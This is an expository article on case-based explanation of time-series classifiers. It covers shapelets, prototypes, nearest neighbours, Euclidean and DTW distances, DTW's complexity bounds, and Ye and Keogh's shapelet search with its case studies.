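# Shapelets and Prototypes: Explaining Sequence Classification by Similarity to Known Cases

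## Explaining a decision by showing similar cases

Case-based explanation accounts for the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, by showing earlier inputs that resemble the new one. Much of the research on it concerns sequences, which are data with items in a fixed order, such as heartbeat recordings, motion-sensor traces, sentences and proteins. This research often uses two kinds of stored case, shapelets and prototypes. A shapelet is a short segment whose presence or absence in a series helps to tell classes apart. A prototype is a representative case, stored or learned, that a model compares with each new input.

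An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity. A single heartbeat, cut out of the trace and measured at 96 moments, becomes a list of 96 numbers. Suppose a computer holds 100 such beats, each marked as normal or as a sign of myocardial infarction (a heart attack). When a new beat comes in, the program compares it with all 100, finds that the closest one is marked as infarction, and labels the new beat abnormal. That stored beat is the explanation. A cardiologist can overlay the two traces and judge whether the resemblance justifies the label.

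The beats in this example come from a real dataset, ECG200. RDocumentation's *ecg200*, a help page for the statistics language R, lists 133 normal beats and 67 infarction beats. Half of the 200 serve as stored cases and half as a test. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, report that copying the label of the closest stored beat gives the wrong answer for 12 per cent of the test beats. The help page misleadingly describes the labels as marking healthy and sick subjects. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced the data to the thesis in which they first appeared and found that all 200 beats came from one recording of one patient. The 88 per cent accuracy therefore measures how well the method recognises more beats from that recording, not how well it would work on another patient.

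A time series is a sequence of numbers in time order. It is univariate if each step holds one number, as in a heartbeat recording, and multivariate if each step holds several, as when sensors on both wrists of a cricket umpire each record movement along three axes. A class label is the category a sequence belongs to. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, define classification as learning a function that takes a series and returns a probability for each class. The function is learned from labelled sequences called the training data. Researchers then count its errors on the test data, which are other labelled sequences kept out of training.

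### Nearest neighbours and two complaints about them

Ming and Qu (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, describe case-based reasoning as drawing conclusions about a new input by comparing it with a few exemplary cases. They point out that people often reason this way, as when a physician diagnoses from experience with past patients or a mechanic predicts a breakdown by recalling vehicles with the same symptoms. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) gives a medical example. A survival model might place a patient between an earlier patient who died soon and another who lived moderately long, and so predict an intermediate risk. This shows the doctor which past patients the new one resembles, whereas a list of weighted measurements would show which measurements matter.

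The heartbeat program uses nearest-neighbour classification, the simplest form of case-based reasoning. The method needs labelled training cases and a distance, which is a rule that gives a small number for two similar sequences and a large one for two dissimilar ones. To classify a new series *x*, it computes the distance to every training series and copies the label of the closest one. A common variant uses several neighbours instead of one. The basic method returns only a label, without a probability, so the user cannot tell whether the decision was close or clear.

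Nearest neighbour looks crude, but it is hard to beat. When Ye and Keogh proposed the shapelet in *Time Series Shapelets* (2009), they described nearest neighbour as the most accurate and robust method then available for time series. They proposed an alternative because they had two complaints about it.

One drawback of a nearest-neighbour classifier is that it has to store the whole training set and search it for each new input. For ECG200, this takes only 100 comparisons of 96 numbers each. But *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) lists a dataset named InsectWingbeat with 30,000 training cases, each with 200 channels of 78 steps. A plain search would run through all 468 million numbers to label one new recording. Elaborate distance measures add more work. For the outlines of objects that may have rotated, Ye and Keogh put the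 work of the best whole-series comparison at the number of stored cases times the cube of the series length. Checking for one shapelet takes work proportional to the length of the series times the length of the shapelet, and they expected a difference of more than a thousandfold on real problems.

The second complaint was that nearest neighbour, in their words, "does not tell us anything about why" an object received its class. The method does at least identify the neighbour. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026), in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, still recommend nearest-neighbour classifiers as simple and interpretable benchmarks, even with dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that lets two series stretch or shrink in time before they are compared. Theissler and colleagues, by contrast, count a distance-based classifier as transparent only if a user can retrieve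 the matching series and the distance is simple enough, and they left classifiers that rely on distances like DTW out of their survey.

Whether the nearest neighbour explains a label depends on what the user wants to know. The neighbour shows which case determined the label but not which part of that case mattered, because the distance adds up small differences over the entire length of the series. A doctor who sees two similar heartbeats may suppose that the program matched the dip after the main spike when the match came mostly from the flat parts on either side.

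Ye and Keogh illustrated the problem with leaves. Stinging nettle and a plant that people confuse with it, *Verbena urticifolia*, have leaves of nearly the same outline. Tracing the outline turns each leaf into a series of numbers, but a nearest-neighbour classifier on these series did not do significantly better than random guessing, with either the ordinary distance or DTW, because insect bites and differences in stem length changed the outline more than the species did. The useful difference was where the stem meets the leaf, at almost a right angle in the nettle and at a much shallower angle in the other plant. A short segment covering that joint distinguished the two species. That segment is a shapelet, which a computer can find by searching the training series for the segment that best separates the classes. The example is small, and Ye and Keogh call it contrived, but it answers both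 complaints, because the program keeps one segment instead of all the leaves and a botanist can describe that segment in words.

*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) repeats Karolczak and Stefanowski's argument that users shown a similar example must also learn which features make it similar. Newer systems address this by marking the relevant part. *ProtoSSL* (2026), a prototype model for ECGs, shows the test recording beside the stored prototype and highlights the one-second interval in each that the model used for matching. The display also shows that second in all 12 leads, the standard set of electrical views of the heart, and gives a similarity score for the pair.

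### Points, segments and whole cases

Theissler and colleagues sort methods for explaining a decision about a series by how much of the series each explanation refers to. The finest-grained explanations give every time point a relevance score. For the heartbeat, this would be 96 scores, usually drawn as colours along the trace. These heatmaps are quick to compute, but the reader has to work out why a coloured point matters. Theissler and colleagues judge them promising for domain experts but ineffective for general users. However, in one study they review, two doctors found no medical significance in the highlighted parts of ECGs because the highlights never covered an entire interval, the unit in which doctors read ECGs.

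Shapelets are a form of explanation by segment, which starts from stretches of the series. Theissler and colleagues distinguish between segments copied directly from a series and segments that need not match any series exactly. They put shapelets in the second group because some methods compute a shapelet's form instead of cutting it out of the data. A shapelet also applies more widely than a neighbour. The angle of the nettle's stem is informative about every leaf of the species, whereas the nearest leaf on file explains one decision about one leaf.

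The coarsest explanations refer to a whole instance, such as the nearest neighbour or a prototype that summarises a group of similar series. A prototype can be a real recording or an artificial one, like the average of a cluster. Counterfactuals, which show the smallest change to the input that would have altered the label, also refer to a whole instance.

Prototypes fall into both of the last two groups, because some methods learn prototypes of entire series and others learn prototypes of segments. The literature often uses "prototype" for both. The term *prototypical part* refers specifically to a prototype that stands for a segment of a training sequence. A whole-series prototype does not address the second complaint, but a prototypical part narrows the search for the reason to a stretch of the input, much as a shapelet does.

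### Built-in and post hoc explanations

An explanation that shows two similar heartbeats can be built-in or post hoc. A nearest-neighbour program's explanation is built-in because the program takes its label from the stored beat it shows. A separate procedure computes a post hoc explanation for a finished model. For example, after an ordinary neural network has labelled a heartbeat, somebody could look up a training beat of the same class that resembles it. The method LIME also works post hoc but does not show cases. It alters the input many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to those records to estimate which parts of the input mattered.

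Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* that post hoc explanation takes extra computation and makes the user wait until the model has finished. Ming and Qu raise a more serious problem, which is that such an explanation can be incomplete or inaccurate about how the model reached its decision. The user cannot see this from the picture, because two similar beats look just as convincing when their resemblance played no part in the decision.

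Built-in explanations do not entirely avoid the difficulty, because many recent models compare sequences only after transforming them. A neural network called an encoder turns each sequence into a list of numbers, its embedding. Ming and Qu's model, for example, processes a customer review word by word and produces a list of the same length whether the review has five words or fifty, so any two reviews can be compared. The model then measures how close the new embedding is to the embeddings of its prototypes and uses these measurements to assign the label.

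The closeness is part of the computation, so in this sense the explanation is built in. But it doesn't explain why the encoder put two sequences close together. Theissler and colleagues object to prototype methods in general because the networks that produce the prototypes remain unexplained. The second complaint about nearest neighbours therefore applies here too, with the further problem that the distance is now between lists of numbers that no doctor can read.

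### The datasets behind most experiments

Researchers usually test new methods of this kind on one of two public collections. The UCR archive, named after the University of California, Riverside, holds univariate datasets. It began in 2002 with 16, grew to 85 by 2015 and has had 128 since 2018. Each dataset comes with a fixed split into training and test data and with the error rates of nearest-neighbour classifiers, so anyone can compare a new method with the same baseline. Dau and colleagues, who maintain the archive, show why researchers should test a method on all the datasets. They discarded the first quarter of every series before measuring distances, a silly idea that lowered the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19 of the 85 older datasets. They made it look like an advance by reporting only 20 datasets on which it did better, one of them by less than a point.

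The University of East Anglia (UEA) archive followed in 2018 with 30 multivariate datasets. Nine cover human activity, such as cricket umpires' signals, and others contain brain recordings, heart recordings and sound. Training sets range from 12 to 30,000 cases, and series lengths from 8 to 17,984 steps. In 2026 Middlehurst and colleagues expanded the collection to 133 datasets under the name Multiverse, but most published results still use the original 30.

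Scores on these collections should be read cautiously. Swelam and colleagues traced all 128 UCR datasets to their sources and judged that 52 pose no real prediction problem. One of these, ShapeletSim, consists of artificial shapes hidden in noise, and its makers designed it so that shapelet methods would succeed. In 41 datasets the test data are not independent of the training data, and for another 65 there is too little documentation to tell.

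Some test series are exact copies of training series, which makes any method that answers from stored cases look better than it is. In Crop, a dataset of satellite measurements, 2,753 of the 16,800 test series also appear in the training set. Even MiniRocket, a fast classifier that does not store cases, labelled 99 per cent of these duplicates correctly, compared with 72 per cent of the rest. A nearest-neighbour classifier would find each duplicate at distance zero and present a copy of the input as the similar case.

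Swelam and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhang, Batista and Kanhere scrambled the order of the time steps in the same way for every series in a dataset. Accuracy barely changed on roughly a third of the 112 datasets they tried. A classifier can solve those tasks from the values at fixed positions, so a shapelet that separates the classes there may do so because of its position, in which case a reader would be wrong to credit its shape.

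## Measuring the distance between sequences

To avoid that mistake, a reader has to know which differences between two sequences the program's distance measure counts and which it ignores. Two heartbeats of the same kind can differ in height, speed and the timing of the spike, and the common distance measures treat these differences differently.

Euclidean distance is the simplest. It applies to two series of the same length *m* and pairs the first value with the first, the second with the second, and so on:

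d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₘ − yₘ)²)

Squaring gives large gaps extra weight. A single gap of 4 adds 16 to the sum, while four gaps of 1 add only 4. Programs often skip the square root because it never changes which of two distances is smaller. The number of operations is proportional to the length of the series.

Euclidean distance compares two sequences step by step, so it is sensitive to shifts in time. If a technician cuts a heartbeat out of the recording two steps too late, both sides of the spike line up with the wrong values, and the distance to a correctly cut copy can be larger than the distance to a different kind of beat.

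### Sliding a short segment along a series

A shapelet is usually much shorter than the series, so the program has to look for the place where it fits best. Ye and Keogh do this with a sliding window. A window of length *l* fits into a series of length *m* at *m* − *l* + 1 positions. The program computes the distance between the shapelet *S* and the segment under the window at each position, and the smallest result is the matching distance:

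matching distance(S, T) = the minimum of d(S, Tₚ) over p = 1, …, m − l + 1

Here Tₚ is the segment of the series *T* that starts at position *p*. For the shapelet (0, 2, 0) and the series (1, 0, 2, 1, 0), three windows fit:

| Start | Segment | Squared gaps | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 2) | 1 + 4 + 4 | 9 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 1) | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 + 1 + 0 | 5 |

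The best match starts at the second position, and the matching distance is √1 = 1. The program can stop partway through the last row because the first gap there adds 4 to the sum, already more than the best sum so far, 1. Ye and Keogh use this technique, called early abandoning, throughout their search. It saves a good deal of time in practice, but in the worst case, comparing a 20-step shapelet with a 96-step heartbeat still takes 1,540 subtractions, 20 for each of 77 windows.

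Because the program keeps only the smallest distance, it doesn't record where the match was. A dip near the start of a beat gives the same matching distance as an identical dip near the end. This helps when a pattern can occur anywhere but hurts when its position matters. The program also doesn't record how many matches there were. Mueen, Keogh and Young (2011), in *Logical-Shapelets*, point out that a yes-or-no test for the presence of a shapelet cannot separate two classes that differ only in how often a pattern occurs.

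Every series has a best match, even if nothing in it resembles the shapelet. A display that highlights the best-matching stretch without giving its distance can therefore suggest a resemblance that isn't there. Methods that learn the values of a shapelet replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, the soft minimum.

### Same shape, different size

The segments (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both rise in even steps, but the Euclidean distance between them is about 33.7. Z-normalisation removes this difference by subtracting the segment's mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. The first segment has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.816, and the second has mean 20 and standard deviation 8.16. Both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the distance between them falls to 0.

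Mueen and colleagues call normalisation a critical step, because even tiny differences in scale or offset quickly outweigh a similarity in shape. A sensor with slightly poorer contact, for example, may record the same movement at a lower height. When a program looks for a shapelet, it normalises the shapelet once and each window separately. In the example above, normalising changes the three squared distances from 9, 1 and 5 to about 11.2, 0.8 and 6.0, so the best match stays the same.

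After z-normalisation, sequences match if they have the same shape, regardless of size. This can remove information a doctor would look for. One sign of a heart attack is a raised stretch of the ECG after the main spike. If a shapelet covers only that stretch, normalisation removes its height, making it identical to a normal stretch of the same shape. A longer shapelet that also includes some of the baseline keeps the difference, because it contains both levels.

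Nearly flat segments cause a different problem. Suppose a resting sensor records (5.00, 5.01, 5.00). The standard deviation is about 0.005, and dividing by such a small number turns the tiny rise in the middle into a peak. The normalized segment is (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71). The shapelet (0, 2, 0) normalizes to the same values, so the program treats noise as a perfect match for a spike.

A completely flat segment such as (5, 5, 5) has a standard deviation of 0, so the division is impossible. Programmers commonly set a minimum standard deviation and turn every segment below it into a row of zeros. This prevents the false match, but it makes a flat line count as more similar to a spike than a slope is. The squared values of a normalised segment of length *m* always add up to *m*, so a row of three zeros is at squared distance 3 from the normalised spike, while the falling slope (2, 1, 0), once normalised,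 is at 6. Anyone who finds a match on a quiet stretch of a recording should check it against the original values.

Distances also grow with the number of values compared, which makes it hard to choose between a short shapelet and a long one. If every value is off by 0.5, the Euclidean distance is 1.58 for a segment of 10 steps and 3.16 for one of 40. Mueen and colleagues therefore divide the sum of squares by the length before taking the root:

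√((1/m) × ((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₘ − yₘ)²))

Both segments then have a distance of 0.5. For z-normalised segments, this length-normalised distance equals √(2(1 − C)), where C is their correlation, from −1 to 1. The distance is 0 for identical segments, 1.41 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for a segment and its mirror image. Mueen and colleagues' formula for the sliding version uses the lowest correlation among the windows. This must be a slip, since the best match has the highest correlation, and their pseudocode correctly takes the smallest distance.

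Length normalisation does not make short and long shapelets fully comparable. Any rising pair of values becomes (−1, 1) after z-normalisation, so a rising two-step shapelet matches every rising pair perfectly, whatever the size of the rise. Averaging can also hide a large error at a single step. If a segment of 100 steps fits exactly except at one step, where it is off by 2, its length-normalised distance is only 0.2.

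### Letting time stretch

Speech researchers developed dynamic time warping (DTW) in the 1970s because people say the same word at different speeds. In *Dynamic Time Warping in the Low-Distance Regime*, Boneh, Golan and Kociumaka (2026) define the DTW distance by repeating any values in either sequence, any number of times, until both sequences have the same length, and then adding up the differences between paired values. The distance is the smallest total that any choice of repetitions can give. Here each difference is squared, though some authors use the absolute difference or count 1 for each mismatch.

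The sequences (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0) contain the same pulse one step apart. Four of the six pairs of values differ by 1, so the Euclidean distance is √4 = 2. Repeating the last 0 of the first sequence and the first 0 of the second turns both into (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0), so the DTW distance is 0. Boneh and colleagues note that the DTW distance is 0 exactly when the two sequences are identical after each run of equal values is reduced to a single copy. Here, both sequences reduce to (0, 1, 2, 1, 0).

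Trying every possible repetition would take far too long, so the standard algorithm fills a grid instead. Each row stands for a value of the first sequence and each column for a value of the second. The entry D(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first *i* values of one sequence with the first *j* values of the other:

D(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + min{ D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1) }

The grid starts with D(1, 1) = (x₁ − y₁)², and entries outside it count as infinite. The three terms in the braces are the three steps by which a match can continue: the first sequence moves on, the second moves on, or both do. For the two pulses the grid looks like this, with the cheapest path in bold:

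| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | **0** | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **0** | **0** | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | 5 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **1** | 6 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| **0** | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | **0** | **0** |

For instance, the entry in the fourth row and third column pairs 2 with 2, with a difference of 0. The entries above it, to its left and on the diagonal are 1, 1 and 0. Adding the smallest of these to the difference gives 0. The distance between the sequences is the entry in the bottom right corner.

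A warping band limits how far the path may stray from the diagonal by filling only the cells where *i* and *j* differ by at most *w*. With *w* = 0, only the diagonal remains and the result is the squared Euclidean distance, 4 in this example. Setting *w* = 1 is enough to allow the path above. The band also reduces computation, from 9,216 cells to 1,734 for two heartbeats of 96 steps with *w* = 9.

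The stronger reason for a band is that unlimited warping can hide an important difference. In a normal heartbeat, a small wave comes shortly before the main spike, and a long delay between the two is the defining sign of one kind of heart block. In crude form, a delayed beat is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0) and a normal beat is (0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0). Both become (0, 1, 0, 2, 0) when consecutive repeats are merged, so their DTW distance is 0 and a classifier using it cannot tell them apart. With a band of *w* = 1, warping cannot match the two spikes, and the distance rises to 8, the same as the squared Euclidean distance.

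Warping doesn't always help, even when speed varies. On recordings of an actor's hand with and without a gun, Ye and Keogh report that nearest neighbour was right on 91.3 per cent of the test series with Euclidean distance, 90.7 per cent with unlimited DTW and 91.3 per cent with constrained DTW. Unlimited DTW therefore got one more of the 150 series wrong than the other two. DTW also did no better than Euclidean distance on their light spectra of wheat samples. A spectrum is a sequence ordered by wavelength, and stretching it has no obvious physical meaning.

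A program can also combine sliding and warping by finding the stretch of a long series with the smallest DTW distance to a short pattern. Boneh and colleagues give a running time proportional to the length of the series times the length of the pattern, so in the worst case it grows no faster than that of plain matching.

### Whether exact warping must be slow

The number of cells in the full grid is the product of the two lengths, so doubling both lengths quadruples the work. Comparing two series of 17,984 steps, the longest in the UEA archive, takes about 323 million cells. In *Dynamic Time Warping and Geometric Edit Distance* (2016), Gold and Sharir broke the nearly fifty-year-old quadratic bound, but only by a factor of about log log *n*, where *n* is the length. For 17,984 steps, that factor is less than 4, even before counting the overhead of their more complicated method.

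A more useful algorithm would be strongly subquadratic, with a running time such as n^1.9. Bringmann and Künnemann (2015), in *Quadratic Conditional Lower Bounds for String Problems and Dynamic Time Warping*, and, independently, Abboud, Backurs and Vassilevska Williams gave a reason to think that none exists by proving that such an algorithm would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns logical formulas made of conditions on *k* true-or-false variables each. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied by trying every setting of its *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. SETH is the conjecture that for every ε above 0 there is a *k* for which no algorithm can decide this in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

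The proof uses an intermediate problem called orthogonal vectors. Given two collections of lists of 0s and 1s, the problem is to decide whether some list from the first and some list from the second never have a 1 in the same place. Comparing every pair takes quadratic time. A fast algorithm for DTW would give a fast one for orthogonal vectors, which would give a fast one for the formulas.

In Boneh and colleagues' version of the first step, each mismatch adds 1 to the distance. The DTW distance between the strings *ab* and *ba* is 2. It stays 2 if either the *a* at the start of the first string or the *b* at the start of the second is doubled, but rises to 3 if both are, giving *aab* and *bba*. A doubled letter can therefore represent a 1 in a list of 0s and 1s, and the distance goes up only where both lists have a 1. With long separators between such pieces, one can work out from the DTW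 distance between the two whole strings how many positions have a 1 in both lists.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published algorithms that refute SETH. For every fixed *k*, they solve the formula problem in time that grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any *c* above 0. In the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow stresses that the failure of a hypothesis does not make its implications false. The 2015 proofs remain correct, but SETH no longer gives a reason to think a fast DTW algorithm is impossible.

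Boneh and colleagues, writing the month before the refutation, point out that the 2015 bounds need only the hypothesis that solving the orthogonal vectors problem takes quadratic time. SETH implies this hypothesis but does not follow from it, so the hypothesis could be true even though SETH is false. It has lost much of its support, though. A second hypothesis, about finding certain dense groups in networks, also implied that the problem is hard for vectors of moderate length, but *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) disproved it in November. Fischer concludes that many problems with bounds of this kind may have faster algorithms.

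Researchers have begun to look for new grounds for believing that exact DTW needs roughly quadratic time. OpenAI's guarantee covers only conditions of fixed length, so *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a hypothesis about formulas whose conditions grow slowly with the number of variables. If it holds, no deterministic algorithm computes exact DTW in strongly subquadratic time, even for series with only the values 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The hypothesis was proposed a few weeks after its predecessor fell and has not had time to earn much trust. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues for bounds that need no hypothesis. Its results on orthogonal vectors leave the question about DTW open because they concern circuits with a fixed number of layers, which are much weaker than ordinary computers.

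Approximating the distance may not save much time either. Wang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Hardness of Approximating Dynamic Time Warping*, shows that under a different hypothesis, Gap Block Disjointness, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the true distance in strongly subquadratic time.

No strongly subquadratic algorithm for exact DTW on arbitrary series seems to have been found by early December 2026, though there are fast methods for special inputs, such as sequences with only two different values or with long runs of equal values. The quadratic barrier therefore reflects what people and machines have found so far, and the theory supporting it is weaker than it was a year ago. A faster exact algorithm would matter little for explanation, since it would compute the same distance, only sooner.

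### What a small distance entitles a reader to conclude

The next table lists what one can truthfully say about a close match under each distance and what information that distance discards.

| Distance | True of a close match | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, original values | "The two recordings have nearly the same value at every step." | Nothing |
| Euclidean, after z-normalising both series | "They have nearly the same shape at the same times." | Size and overall level |
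| Matching distance, original values | "Somewhere in this recording is a stretch with nearly the same values as the shapelet." | Position and number of matches |
| Matching distance, z-normalised | "Somewhere in this recording is a stretch with nearly the same shape as the shapelet." | Position, number of matches, size and level |
| Matching distance, z-normalised and length-normalised | "Somewhere is a stretch whose shape differs little from the shapelet's on average." | The same, and the length of the match |
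| DTW without a band | "The two recordings pass through nearly the same values in the same order." | Speed, and when things happen |
| DTW with a band of *w* steps | "They do so, and no matched values lie more than *w* steps apart." | Timing differences of up to *w* steps |

These sentences are true only if the distance is small. The nearest neighbour of a new recording may still be far away, so the user can conclude only that no stored recording is closer. To say more, they need the distance and some idea of how far apart recordings of the same class usually are.

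The sentences also assume that the program compares recorded values. Neural networks with prototypes instead compare embeddings, and they usually convert the distance between two embeddings into a similarity score. A small distance does not by itself imply that the recordings agree in value, shape or order.

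## Finding a shapelet by search

The search method that Ye and Keogh proposed compares recorded values, without an encoder, and every shapelet it returns is a piece of a real training series. In principle any short list of numbers could serve as a shapelet, which would leave infinitely many to try. Ye and Keogh try only segments that occur in the training data, on the assumption that series of the same class share similar segments. The user sets a minimum and a maximum length, and the program works through five steps:

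1. Cut every segment of every permitted length out of every training series. Each segment is a candidate.
2. Compute the matching distance from the candidate to each training series, which is the distance to the best-fitting segment of that series.
3. Place the training series on a line in order of these distances. The series that contains the candidate always sits at 0.
4. Try a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbours on the line, and note the one that best separates the classes.
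5. Keep the candidate if it separates the classes better than the best one so far, and go on to the next.

Moving a threshold between two neighbours does not change which series lie on which side, so ten series need only nine thresholds.

### Information gain

To measure how well a threshold separates the classes, Ye and Keogh use information gain, a quantity that older decision-tree methods also use. It depends on entropy, which measures how mixed a set is. If a set *D* contains classes A and B in the proportions p(A) and p(B), its entropy is

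I(D) = −p(A) ln p(A) − p(B) ln p(B)

The entropy is 0 if all the series belong to one class, and it reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, if the classes are equally frequent. With more than two classes, the formula has one term for each. A threshold divides *D* into two parts, D₁ and D₂, which hold the fractions f₁ and f₂ of the series. The information gain is the entropy that the division removes:

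Gain = I(D) − f₁ I(D₁) − f₂ I(D₂)

The paper's example has six series of class A and four of class B, so the entropy before any division is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.6730. The best candidate so far has five A series to the left of its threshold, with the sixth A series and all four B series to the right. The entropy is 0 on the left and −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.5004 on the right. Each side holds half of the series, so the gain is 0.6730 − 0.5 × 0.5004 = 0.4228.

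Other thresholds on the same line give a lower gain. If the stray A series lies just beyond the first B series, a threshold after it would put all six A series on the left, along with one B series, and the gain would fall to 0.3859.

### Dropping a candidate before measuring it fully

Trying every candidate takes a long time. The Trace dataset has 200 series of 275 steps. If a shapelet may have any length from 3 to 275, each series contains 273 segments of length 3, 272 of length 4, and so on down to one of length 275. This gives 37,401 segments per series and 7,480,200 candidates in all. The search must compute the matching distance from each candidate to each of the 200 series, about 1.5 billion distances, which Ye and Keogh estimated would take three days. Mueen and colleagues calculated that the number of operations grows with the square of the number of series and the fourth power of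 their length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by sixteen.

Early abandoning, which stops adding up a distance once it exceeds the best match so far, saves some of this computation. Dropping whole candidates saves more. Computing a gain takes much less time than computing the distances it is based on, so after each new distance the program works out the highest gain the candidate could still reach. If that is lower than the best gain so far, it drops the candidate.

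In the ten-series example, suppose the program has measured a new candidate's distance to five series. The other five could fall into the line in 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 10 = 30,240 ways, but the program checks only the two most favourable. The first places all the remaining A series at the far right and all the remaining B series at the far left, and the second does the reverse. The better of the two puts four A series on one side of the threshold and leaves two A series with the four B series on the other, for a gain of 0.6730 − 0.6 × 0.6365 = 0.2911. The best candidate so far has a gain of 0.4228, so the program drops the new one after measuring five distances instead of ten.

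For two classes, this pruning is safe because it removes only candidates that could not have been chosen. It works best if the program alternates between series from the two classes. If the program measured all the A series first, a perfect separation would remain possible until it reached the first B series, so it could not drop any candidates before then.

Ye and Keogh timed the search on simulated recordings of lightning, each 2,000 steps long. With 160 recordings, the plain search took about five days. Early abandoning halved the time, and pruning by gain cut it more than a hundredfold. Together they cut it about a thousandfold, which would reduce five days to about seven minutes.

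The pruning is less useful with more classes. Lines, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *A Shapelet Transform for Time Series Classification*, point out that three or more classes have no simple best arrangement, so in the worst case the program must check every way of assigning classes to the two sides. In their implementation the extra checking took more time than it saved, so they left the pruning out.

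Mueen and colleagues made the search up to 27 times faster again on 24 UCR datasets, partly by storing running sums for every pair of series. The program can use these sums to compute the distance between any two normalised segments in a few operations, whatever their length. This uses more memory, since each pair of series needs a table with an entry for every pair of positions.

Mueen and colleagues also save time by reusing results from similar candidates. If two candidates of the same length are at distance *R* from each other, their matching distances to any series differ by at most *R*. The program takes the line of a poor candidate and moves every series within *R* of the threshold to whichever side suits its class. If the gain is too low even in this best-case arrangement, the program skips the similar candidate. For more than two classes, they use a shortcut that could in theory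 discard the best candidate, though it never did so on the 13 multi-class datasets they tried.

### Building and reading a tree

One shapelet and its threshold divide the training series into two groups. To handle more classes, or two classes that one shapelet does not separate, Ye and Keogh build a decision tree. The program finds the best shapelet for the whole training set, divides the set, and searches again within each part. To label a new series, it starts at the top of the tree and computes the matching distance to the shapelet there. The series goes to the left branch if the distance is below the threshold and to the right branch otherwise. The program repeats this at each branch until the series reaches an end point with a label.

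The tree for the two kinds of leaf has a single shapelet, which comes from a *Verbena urticifolia* leaf and covers the shallow angle between stem and leaf. If a new leaf has a segment whose distance from the shapelet is less than the threshold of 5.1, the program labels the leaf *Verbena*. Otherwise it labels it stinging nettle. The program doesn't check for the nettle's almost right angle, which Ye and Keogh use to describe the shapelet, so it would also label a leaf as nettle if the stem had broken off.

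In general, a "yes" in such a tree gives the user a matching segment to inspect, while a "no" means only that nothing in the series was close enough. The same is true of the tree for the Gun/NoGun recordings, which track the position of an actor's right hand. The actor either draws a gun from a hip holster, points it and puts it back, or makes the same movement with an empty hand and a pointing finger. The shapelet comes from the recordings without a gun and covers a small dip near the end, with a threshold of 38.94. The tree labels a recording "Gun" if it has no such dip.

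To find out what caused the dip, Ye and Keogh went back to the video. Without a gun, the actor drops her hand to her side, inertia carries it slightly too far, and she corrects the movement. With a gun, she feels for the holster and lowers her hand more carefully. This is a good explanation, but most of it came from people interpreting the video. The shapelet identifies the moment, but someone without the video would have seen only a dip in a curve.

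The thresholds are hard to interpret on their own. The paper's pseudocode sums squared differences without taking the root, and Lines and colleagues note that the original shapelet papers never mention normalisation. A threshold computed this way depends on the shapelet's length and the recording's units, so 38.94 is not necessarily a looser criterion than 5.1. To judge whether a match is close, a user needs to see where the training series lie on the line.

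### The four case studies

Ye and Keogh compared their trees with nearest-neighbour classifiers on four problems:

| Problem | Classes | Training series | Test series | Shapelet tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrowheads | 3 | 36 | 175 | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| Heraldic shields | 3 | 30 | 129 | 89.9% | 82.9% |
| Gun/NoGun | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| Wheat | 7 | 49 | 726 | 72.6% | 44.1% |

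The program treats the arrowheads and the shields as outlines, as it does the leaves, and the rival classifier allows for rotation. The arrowhead tree first separates Clovis points, an old North American type, by their unnotched base, which has a deep hollow at the bottom. It then separates Avonlea points by their small notches and shallower hollow. Two anthropologists at the researchers' university, Sang-Hee Lee and Taryn Rampley, confirmed that these features distinguish the types. They had also helped with the dataset, and the paper describes no test in which they judged shapelets without knowing which ones the program had chosen.

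The shield tree distinguishes Spanish from French shields by the semicircular bottom of the Spanish ones. Both have right-angled corners at the top, so a segment covering a corner would not separate them. Because the tree uses only part of the outline, it correctly labelled a torn shield of Charles II although much of the drawing was missing. A shapelet tree also handled broken arrowheads better than the nearest-neighbour classifier did.

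Each wheat spectrum is labeled with the year the wheat grew. The dataset mixes several types of wheat whose differences are unrelated to the year, which may be why comparing whole spectra worked so badly. The improvement is by far the largest of the four, but Ye and Keogh do not explain what the segments mean physically. The wheat tree is therefore evidence that shapelets can be accurate, but it shows little about whether people can understand them.

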